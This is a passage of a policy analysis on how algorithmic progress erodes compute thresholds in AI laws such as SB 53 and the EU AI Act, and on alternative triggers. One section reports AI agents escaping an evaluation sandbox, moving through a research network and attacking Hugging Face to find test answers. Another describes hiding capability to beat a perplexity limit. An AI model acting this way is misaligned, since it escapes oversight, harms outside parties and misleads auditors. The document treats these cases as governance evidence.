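
The argument so far depends on skilled researchers being scarce. AI systems that can do research would make research labour cheap, which could either weaken or strengthen the link between compute and progress.

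Whitfill and Wu's model describes how this might work. Algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, the labour supply becomes

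L = H + A × (inference compute) / c

where H is the number of humans and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. Better algorithms now allow more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. If this loop speeds up without any new hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

If compute and labour are complements, a fixed stock of chips limits F however many AI researchers there are. Explosive growth then requires φ to be above 1, in which case even a fixed team of humans could produce it. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. If the inputs are substitutes, explosive growth requires only that φ + λ be above 1, which they consider possible. In their version with near-frontier experiments, better algorithms do not remove the compute limit. They improve the experiments and the main training run in the same proportion, so a company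 can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

Scale-dependent techniques provide a separate argument against an explosion. Forecasters often use a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, the feedback from automated research outweighs diminishing returns. Past data would exaggerate r for a software explosion, because past estimates of efficiency growth include gains that came from larger training runs, and compute would hardly grow during the explosion.

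Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure progress over short intervals. Correcting the gain in his invented example from 3.3 to 2.5 would lower r by about a quarter, since growth rates depend on the logarithms of the gains. An r of 1.5 would drop to 1.1, which still allows an explosion, but an r of 1.2 would drop to 0.9, which rules it out. The correction may be modest, as Davidson thinks, but it could still decide the outcome. His calculation also doesn't cover whether researchers would run short of compute for experiments.

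Those who expect compute to hold back automated research can point to several shortages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour for the tasks AI cannot do, and compute for running experiments, running the AI researchers and training the next model. Models that predict an intelligence explosion sometimes leave some of these out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, studies how better AI does more research per unit of compute and takes over tasks that only humans could do, but it explicitly excludes the possibility that a lack of experimental or training compute prevents the explosion.

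Anthropic provides early evidence of how research changes when AI adds a lot of labour. Its staff guessed on average that AI made them 12 times faster at their own work, while Cotra estimated that the company's algorithmic efficiency was growing only 2 to 3 times as fast as before. In the simple formula for F, 12 times the labour with the same compute gives 1.8 times the effort at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.5 times at an elasticity of 1. Cotra's estimate falls between these results, which is consistent with compute limiting the gains from extra labour but not eliminating them. The gap between the staff's guess and Cotra's estimate could also have other causes, since people tend to overestimate their own speed-up and some tasks still wait for a human.

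AI systems doing research could loosen the compute constraint by learning more from small experiments. If they could predict a large model's behaviour from runs one-thousandth its size, where human researchers need one-hundredth, they could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. The sparse attention result suggests that this would be hardest for techniques whose effects depend on scale, because small runs can be misleading about whether such a technique helps at all.

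Even if progress needs fewer new chips, automating research probably makes a developer's competitive position depend more on the chips it has. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that large investors could run more automated workers and so improve their efficiency further. Suppose two developers each employ 1,000 human researchers, but one has 100 times the other's compute. Their research labour is equal before automation. If the developer with more compute can then run 100,000 AI researchers and the other 1,000, they have 101,000 and 2,000 researchers in total, a ratio of about 50 to 1. If better algorithms then let each chip run ten times as many AI researchers, the ratio rises to 91 to 1.

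A smaller developer can copy techniques that a larger developer publishes or that leak. But it would have to copy them quickly enough to keep pace with a rival whose research was accelerating, and it would still need enough compute to test them and train a model with them.

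## What software progress does to a fixed compute threshold

Most laws on advanced AI cover only models above a compute threshold. Legislators set the threshold when they write the law, but as methods improve, a model as dangerous as those they meant to cover can fall below it.

### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

| Rule | Threshold | Revenue test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
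| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Tell the Commerce Department about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Publish a short report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents | In force |
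| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million a year | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | In force |

In Europe, officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. The American order had a second, much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, calls the order "the first living example of a compute threshold". President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

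The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is now the main American example. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or intends to train one. The duties apply to each model separately. A company that has trained one model above the threshold does not have to publish a report on its next model if that model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable it is. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause does not mention smaller ones.

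New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from those for more than $5 million, so a developer could not escape the law by making a smaller copy. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law and added the same $500 million revenue test. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to report the same kinds of incident as the other two states.

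Governments also differ in how easily they can change a compute threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, and the AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, with the first report due by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. An earlier draft of the bill let the Attorney General adjust them. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' objections, according to a California Assembly analysis. A fixed number in a federal law would be even harder to change. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, whereas Congress can take years to update a law even when its members agree on the change.

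### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to reach today and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the compute needed is

C(t) = C / g^t

and the time it takes to fall by a factor of n is

t = ln n / ln g

The published estimates of g discussed earlier give very different results:

| Yearly gain g | Halving | Tenfold fall | Hundredfold fall |
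|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 11 months | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 3 | 8 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

For example, suppose training a model with some dangerous ability took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when California's governor signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer could have trained such a model below the threshold by mid-May 2026. If efficiency increased tenfold each year, a developer could have done so by mid-January, about two weeks after the law took effect.

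The same formula shows how capable a model can be without crossing the threshold. A model just below a threshold of T has an effective compute of T × g^t, measured by the methods in use when legislators chose the number. European negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If efficiency has tripled every year since, a model just below that threshold in December 2026 is as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023. That is more compute than the original American threshold, though the number in the European law is the same.

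In these calculations, g should be the rate of catch-up progress. The strongest models need not fall below a fixed threshold, because leading developers can use the compute they save for larger training runs. The compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. If that growth continues, more models will cross the threshold each year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 became the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, and that more than 30 models had passed that level by mid-2025. A fixed threshold can therefore cover large models that are no longer impressive and still miss impressive small ones.

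### Why long extrapolations are unsafe

The table uses the same g for training runs of every size, but many techniques help large runs more than small ones, so g may shrink as the compute needed for a capability falls. If efficiency triples each year for runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP but only doubles for runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, the first tenfold fall takes 2.1 years and the second takes 3.3. A hundredfold fall then takes 5.4 years, instead of 4.2 with tripling throughout. For some capabilities, the compute needed may nearly stop falling, since a small model can store only so much knowledge.

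The yearly gain can also change over time. Cotra estimated that algorithmic efficiency at Anthropic was growing two to three times as fast as before. At twice the old speed, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold (3²), and at three times the speed, 27-fold (3³). A tenfold fall in the compute needed would then take about 13 months or 8 months, instead of 25. The faster rate applies at first only to a company with Anthropic's methods, and to others as the methods spread.

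The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. A legislature could pass a law that lowers the threshold by two-thirds each year, but within a few years it might be several times too high or too low. Regulators would do better to measure every year how much compute recent models needed to reach a fixed set of abilities. To do this, they would need developers to disclose their training compute, which most keep secret.

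### Computing that the total leaves out

Even an accurate count of training compute leaves out some of the computing that makes a model capable, most of all inference. A reasoning model can do much better on a hard problem if it writes 100,000 tokens of intermediate steps instead of 1,000, which takes 100 times as much computing. None of that extra computing counts as training compute, so it doesn't change the model's legal status.

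A developer can also replace some training compute with inference compute. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated that developers could often cut training compute about tenfold, with no loss of performance, by using roughly 10 to 100 times as much compute for each answer. A company whose model would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train could therefore train a smaller one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and use more compute for each answer. This would be expensive for a popular chatbot, since the extra cost recurs with every reply. It would cost little for a task done only a few times, such as finding a serious security flaw, which may be the kind of task a regulator worries about.

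Running many copies of a model has a similar effect. A thousand agents working together may do things that one could not, but if they are based on a model with 100 billion parameters and each writes a million tokens, they use only 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, or 1/500,000 of California's threshold.

Post-training compute counts toward the threshold under both the European and Californian rules, but a small amount can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what it had used to train V3. A regulator tracking only total compute would hardly have noticed the change. But R1 was an early case, and companies have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, which makes the total more informative than it was for R1.

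The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but not data generation. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate training text with an older model and 7 × 10²⁵ to train a new one. The total is 1.3 × 10²⁶ under the AI Act, but on a plain reading of SB 53 it is 7 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold.

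Compute thresholds are hardest to apply when a company builds on someone else's model. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model inherits abilities it did not pay to develop. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars on computing to modify a very large open-weight model does not seem to qualify. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

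These limits reasonably protect the thousands of companies that adapt models for harmless purposes. But removing a model's safeguards and distilling a model both take far less compute than any of these limits. To cover them with a compute rule, a government would have to set the threshold so low that it also covered university coursework.

### Most Claude models fell below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them far less. The models below the threshold included some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. He also said that people outside Anthropic generally overestimated how much compute it used. His statement was reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

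*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification by McCandlish that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore did not get a low number by leaving out the stages that have grown most. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, noted that "most" allows for exceptions, and thought that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably passed 10²⁶, and perhaps Opus 5.5 as well. If so, SB 53 covers the top of Anthropic's range but not many of the models just below it.

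The disclosure is surprising because training compute had been growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the training compute of leading models had kept growing fourfold a year from March 2023, it would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026, well above a threshold of 10²⁶. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a tenth of the extrapolated amount. Anthropic may have put the rest of its compute into experiments, inference and a few very large models.

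If outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude, they probably also underestimated how efficient Anthropic's methods were. McCandlish said that compute was a worse guide to how fast frontier AI was advancing than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He added that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

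McCandlish still considered compute an essential input, but wanted regulators also to consider what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research. backslashN was gloomier about international agreements. Some proposals let countries share algorithmic advances openly because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. This fails if smaller, unmonitored clusters are enough. As calculated earlier, 29,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so most of the year's Claude models needed a cluster no larger than that. Inspectors could still find a site that large, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. The disclosure is therefore more damaging to laws with a 10²⁶ threshold than to strict treaties, although strict treaties will face the same problem as efficiency improves.

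Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so nobody outside the company can tell how many were close to the threshold. McCandlish acknowledged that even this much disclosure would help competitors, but thought the issue had become too important to keep secret.

### Why California could not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. The agents found an unknown flaw in that service,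 moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. McCandlish later said that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, IT之家 reports.

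Most of the public evidence points to a different cause. Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident only if two conditions hold: a model above the compute line was involved, and the event fits the definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through the definition, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. It has four categories:

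- someone gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, such as serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

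The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth has an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this exception as covering the test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But they doubt that the agents' behaviour clearly counted as deception, and think it would be even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

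They also object to the definition because, under these laws, a developer has to report an incident only if it involved deception or revealed a new danger, and officials may need the report to find out whether it did.

The compute threshold could also have excluded the incident. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, and leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret. If both models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 53 encouraged OpenAI to report the incident but did not require it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local took this to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, but she could also have meant the compute threshold.

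McCandlish may therefore be right that OpenAI's models were below the compute threshold. But his explanation is incomplete, because on the state's reading of the law, the break-in did not meet the definition of an incident and would not have been reportable even if both models had taken 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Lawmakers would have to change both the threshold and the definition to be sure of hearing about a similar event.

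The compute threshold matters more for SB 53's other duties. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but only for models above the threshold. Such a summary should cover an unreleased model with dangerous hacking skills, but the developer could leave that model out if it took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a review its Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends expanding incident reporting,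 which addresses the problem that Arnold and Llerena identified, and setting baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving companies to write their own. If "all" is meant literally, those standards would apply regardless of size, so a developer could not avoid them by training more efficiently.

Newsom had used a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models and "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

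### The proposal to lower the threshold to 10²⁵

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026, according to IT之家, it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large AI developers. Over the fourteen months between the signing of SB 53 and McCandlish's statement, a tenfold cut would offset efficiency gains of about 7-fold a year. That rate is higher than most estimates for pretraining alone and lower than Epoch AI's estimate for all of training, so the proposed threshold would cover roughly the same capabilities as the original did when SB 53 was signed.

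The main objection is that lower thresholds burden smaller firms and protect large ones from competition. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a more general version of this objection in October 2025, before Anthropic proposed the lower threshold. He accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

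The objection is stronger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²⁶. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 9.3 million chip-hours on H100s running at 30% of their peak speed. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs less than $20 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Reaching the current threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $185 million.

Amodei's answer is still mostly right, although smaller firms are only partly exempt. If legislators changed only the compute threshold in SB 53, a start-up above it would have light duties. It would have to publish seven basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It would also have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and let staff raise safety concerns. The safety framework, risk summaries and fines would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in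 revenue.

McCandlish also argued that the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models would fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and become subject to the law. Rivals with less efficient methods may already be above 10²⁶. This makes it less likely that the change is meant purely to burden competitors, but nobody can check the argument, because McCandlish does not have the other companies' figures either.

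The revenue test has its own weakness, because it counts a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell as small. As methods improve, companies with modest revenue will also be able to train models that only the richest could afford before. The California Legislature anticipated this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

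A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still miss some important models. Epoch AI estimates that R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took almost ten times as much, by the usual formula, but had no comparable reasoning ability. The lower threshold would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one. It would also need lowering again within one to two years if efficiency keeps growing 3- to 10-fold a year.

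Outsiders would also find the lower threshold harder to check. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. These draw around 3 megawatts, well under the 10 megawatts at which outsiders can reliably find a site by satellite. This matters more when a company wants to hide a run than when it reports its own figures. SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify, and to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. A lower compute threshold would be harder to verify, but developers could tell at least as easily whether it applied to them.

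The proposal reached the legislature on 7 December 2026, when Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The bill would also place outside evaluators inside leading companies.

### A poor measure of risk or a useful first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against relying on compute thresholds at all in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker's central claim is that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so governments that set a fixed threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Almost no deployed model met the American threshold when Hooker wrote. Hooker thought governments were guarding against dangers they imagined in larger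 models and giving too little attention to harms from models already in use.

Hooker's evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B (2024) scored higher than Falcon 180B (2023) on standard benchmarks. Llama 3 had less than a twentieth as many parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual formula, training Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training Llama 3 took 7.2 × 10²³, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker also pointed to techniques that improve a model after training or while it answers, which add little or nothing to its training compute. Where governments do use thresholds, she recommended adjusting them over time and combining compute with other measures of risk.

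Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that no government should use it alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take. They proposed using it as a first filter to pick out the models worth examining. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what the developer has to do. Compute suits this purpose because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can verify it to some extent. A benchmark score, by contrast, is available only once the model exists, and a developer can tune the model to the test or let it underperform.

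Both positions accept that the threshold must change over time, but they differ on whether compute still predicts risk well enough to be the first test. Hooker's comparison of Falcon and Llama is weaker evidence against using compute as a filter than against using it as a precise measure, because both models were below every threshold in the table and neither was near the frontier. A filter only needs to catch the dangerous models, and it can also flag some harmless ones.

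McCandlish's disclosure is harder for defenders of the existing thresholds to answer. An evaluation can correct the mistake with modest effort when a threshold catches a harmless model, but no evaluation follows when it misses a dangerous one. Under California's threshold, Anthropic could train a model that advanced the frontier without a legal duty to report on it. Heim and Koessler's reasoning therefore supports a threshold well below 10²⁶ FLOP, with light duties for everyone above it and heavier ones only for models that prove dangerous when tested. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise recommends using a threshold to trigger further scrutiny and having a way to update it.

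The strongest remaining argument for keeping compute in the law is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, while neither the developer nor the regulator can know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. A compute threshold can therefore give officials some warning of a run of, for example, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, provided the threshold is low enough to cover it.

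## Rules that do not rest on the size of a training run

A compute threshold gives early warning only if officials keep it low enough as algorithms improve. Legislators could leave the adjustments to a regulator. They could also base the rules on something else, such as a model's test results, its developer's spending, or the share of a company's chips that goes to research.

### Letting a regulator change the number

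The European Commission can already amend the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers still add up the training compute of each model. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that Governor Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect such thresholds to need very frequent updates because algorithms improve so quickly. They advise governments to let regulators replace the metric as well as the number.

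A regulator first has to decide whether the threshold should cover only the few largest training runs or every model with a particular dangerous ability. A single number cannot keep doing both, because it would have to rise as the largest runs grow and fall as the ability takes less compute to reach.

Suppose the Commission chose the second aim and lowered its threshold in step with algorithmic progress. The table uses the same assumptions as before, H100s running at 30% of their peak speed and renting for $2 an hour:

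| Threshold | Cost of a run at the threshold | Time to get there if efficiency triples each year | If it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $18.5 million | Now | Now |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.9 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10²³ FLOP | $190,000 | 4.2 years | 2 years |

Within two to four years, the Commission would be regulating small start-ups and some university groups. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists sparing small companies, academics and individual researchers as one advantage of a compute threshold. A threshold that falls with the cost of a dangerous ability gradually loses that advantage, because small developers can build the models it is meant to cover. This is the worst weakness of adjustable thresholds, and better drafting would not remove it.

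Changing the threshold also leaves open what counts toward it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several puzzles. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. If a model goes on learning after release, all the computing its customers use might count as training. A company might also use a model above the threshold to discover a much more efficient architecture, then use that architecture to train a new model that stays below it. Regulators in different states could answer these questions differently, so a model could fall under one state's law but not another's.

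The AI Act lets the Commission consider factors other than training compute, including a model's benchmark results, the size of its dataset, and its reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to risky models below the compute threshold. Such alerts are more useful for dealing with a small, capable model than another change to the threshold would be, although the panel has to learn of the model first.

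### Duties that follow test results

A law could instead base a developer's duties on what its model can do. For example, if a model scored above some level on a test of finding software flaws, its developer would have to secure it more tightly or delay its release. The developer, a government institute or an outside evaluator could run the test. The rule would still work as algorithms improved, because a model that finds the flaws gets the same score whether it took 10²⁶ or 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

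Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer learns the test results only after building the model, when it is too late to require care over the training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous tendencies, if they arise, will probably do so during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to determine.

They also think that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Legislators could remove that reason by making the tests compulsory, as Dario Amodei proposed at the end of November 2026. Under his proposal, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and officials could block a training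 run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. But legislators would still need a rule about whose models to test, so a capability trigger needs a first filter, which would probably have to be based on compute or spending.

Officials would also need tests good enough to justify stopping a company. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. Under one option that Lifland and colleagues proposed earlier, a government might require each company to keep existential risk below 1% a month, which would compound to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). Assessors would have to distinguish a 1% monthly risk from a 2% one, and no existing test comes close to that. Lifland and colleagues consider this their ideal system if officials carried it out well, but admit that its subjectivity leaves it open to incompetence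 and abuse.

Perplexity is a more exact measure. Pachocki, of OpenAI, has suggested that developers commit to limits based on perplexity and other measures until they can better understand and monitor their models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version in which, for at least several months, nobody trains a model with lower perplexity than today's models. This limit would apply no matter how little compute a developer used.

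A developer could cheat by making its model look worse than it is. Perplexity rises when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next, so a model that gave zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that at once, but a developer could be subtler. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. Its average loss would rise by about 0.1, which would hide roughly eight months of progress at the rate METR measured for OpenAI's models after February 2026. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to reveal hidden capabilities.

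A perplexity limit does not restrict post-training, even if developers follow it honestly. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that a developer could build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models through post-training alone. They still support the limit as a first standard that developers could extend.

### Regulating the companies that spend the most

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies most likely to build dangerous models, rather than try to determine which models are dangerous. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulators would determine who is covered mainly from company accounts, which they understand far better than training runs.

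Supporters of regulating the whole company take banking as their example. Regulators approve a drug as a product because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory, but a bank's safe product can become dangerous overnight if something fails inside the bank. Likewise, an AI company's riskiest conduct may be unrelated to the size of any model. The company might guard an important algorithmic secret badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together. A company-wide rule can cover all of this without having to define a "new" model, since the company could report at regular intervals on any major new ability in anything it was training, storing or running.

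Faster algorithms do little to weaken a spending trigger at the frontier, because leading companies use the compute they save for more research. Research spending is also a better trigger than revenue, the second test in California's SB 53, because it would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no products. A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat firms under common control as one. With perhaps five to ten American companies at the frontier, such a split would also be easy to spot.

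Small, efficient developers are a much harder case. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company-size thresholds and give DeepSeek as their example. They were thinking mainly of measures such as head count, which could also cover a huge manufacturer that was only trying out AI. Counting only AI research spending would exclude the manufacturer but might also miss a developer like DeepSeek. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run DeepSeek reported for V3 cost about $5.6 million. The company's whole research budget would have had to be almost 180 times that amount to reach $1 billion.

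Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough once models well behind the frontier can help someone build a biological weapon, and say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They would fund the protection of critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own because new risks will usually appear there first.

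They also describe a hybrid that would fix a gap in SB 53. A company that had trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have duties covering all its activities, including its smaller models. If Anthropic's largest models passed that threshold, as some outsiders suspect, the hybrid would cover every Claude model the company released in 2026. It would not cover a company whose best model stayed below the threshold.

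### Audited accounts of a company's compute

None of these rules would slow algorithmic progress. Larsen and Dean, who work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose slowing it by limiting how much of a company's compute goes into making AI more capable (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). Their plan relies on researchers needing chips to test ideas.

The first part is an audited disclosure. Each company logs every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, who started it, and, for research jobs, the code and data. It converts different kinds of chip to a common unit, and AI classifiers and human staff then sort the jobs. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. The second part moves compute out of capabilities research. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with invented figures:

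| Use of compute | Without the limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capabilities work, so the total falls from 66% to 20%. They modelled a lower cap, of 15%, and roughly estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They do not think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use the year to negotiate something more durable. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

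A cut from 66% to 15% leaves a company with 23% of its former research compute. In the simple formula for research effort used earlier, with the number of researchers unchanged, effort would fall to 37% of its old level if compute and researchers are complements (an elasticity of 0.5) and to 55% if they are substitutes (an elasticity of 2). Those figures assume human researchers, but AI researchers run on chips, and that compute would count toward the cap. If AI did all the research, the cap would cut both inputs equally and effort would fall to 23% at any elasticity. The cap therefore becomes stronger as research is automated, while a training threshold becomes weaker.

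A percentage limit, however, grows with the company's total compute. If that total quadrupled, 15% of it would equal 60% of the old total, almost as much as the company used for capabilities before. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, recommends a hard cap on total research compute instead. This cap would not grow with the company, but officials would have to choose the number, and better algorithms would let researchers do more within it every year.

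### Errors in the audit and in the definition

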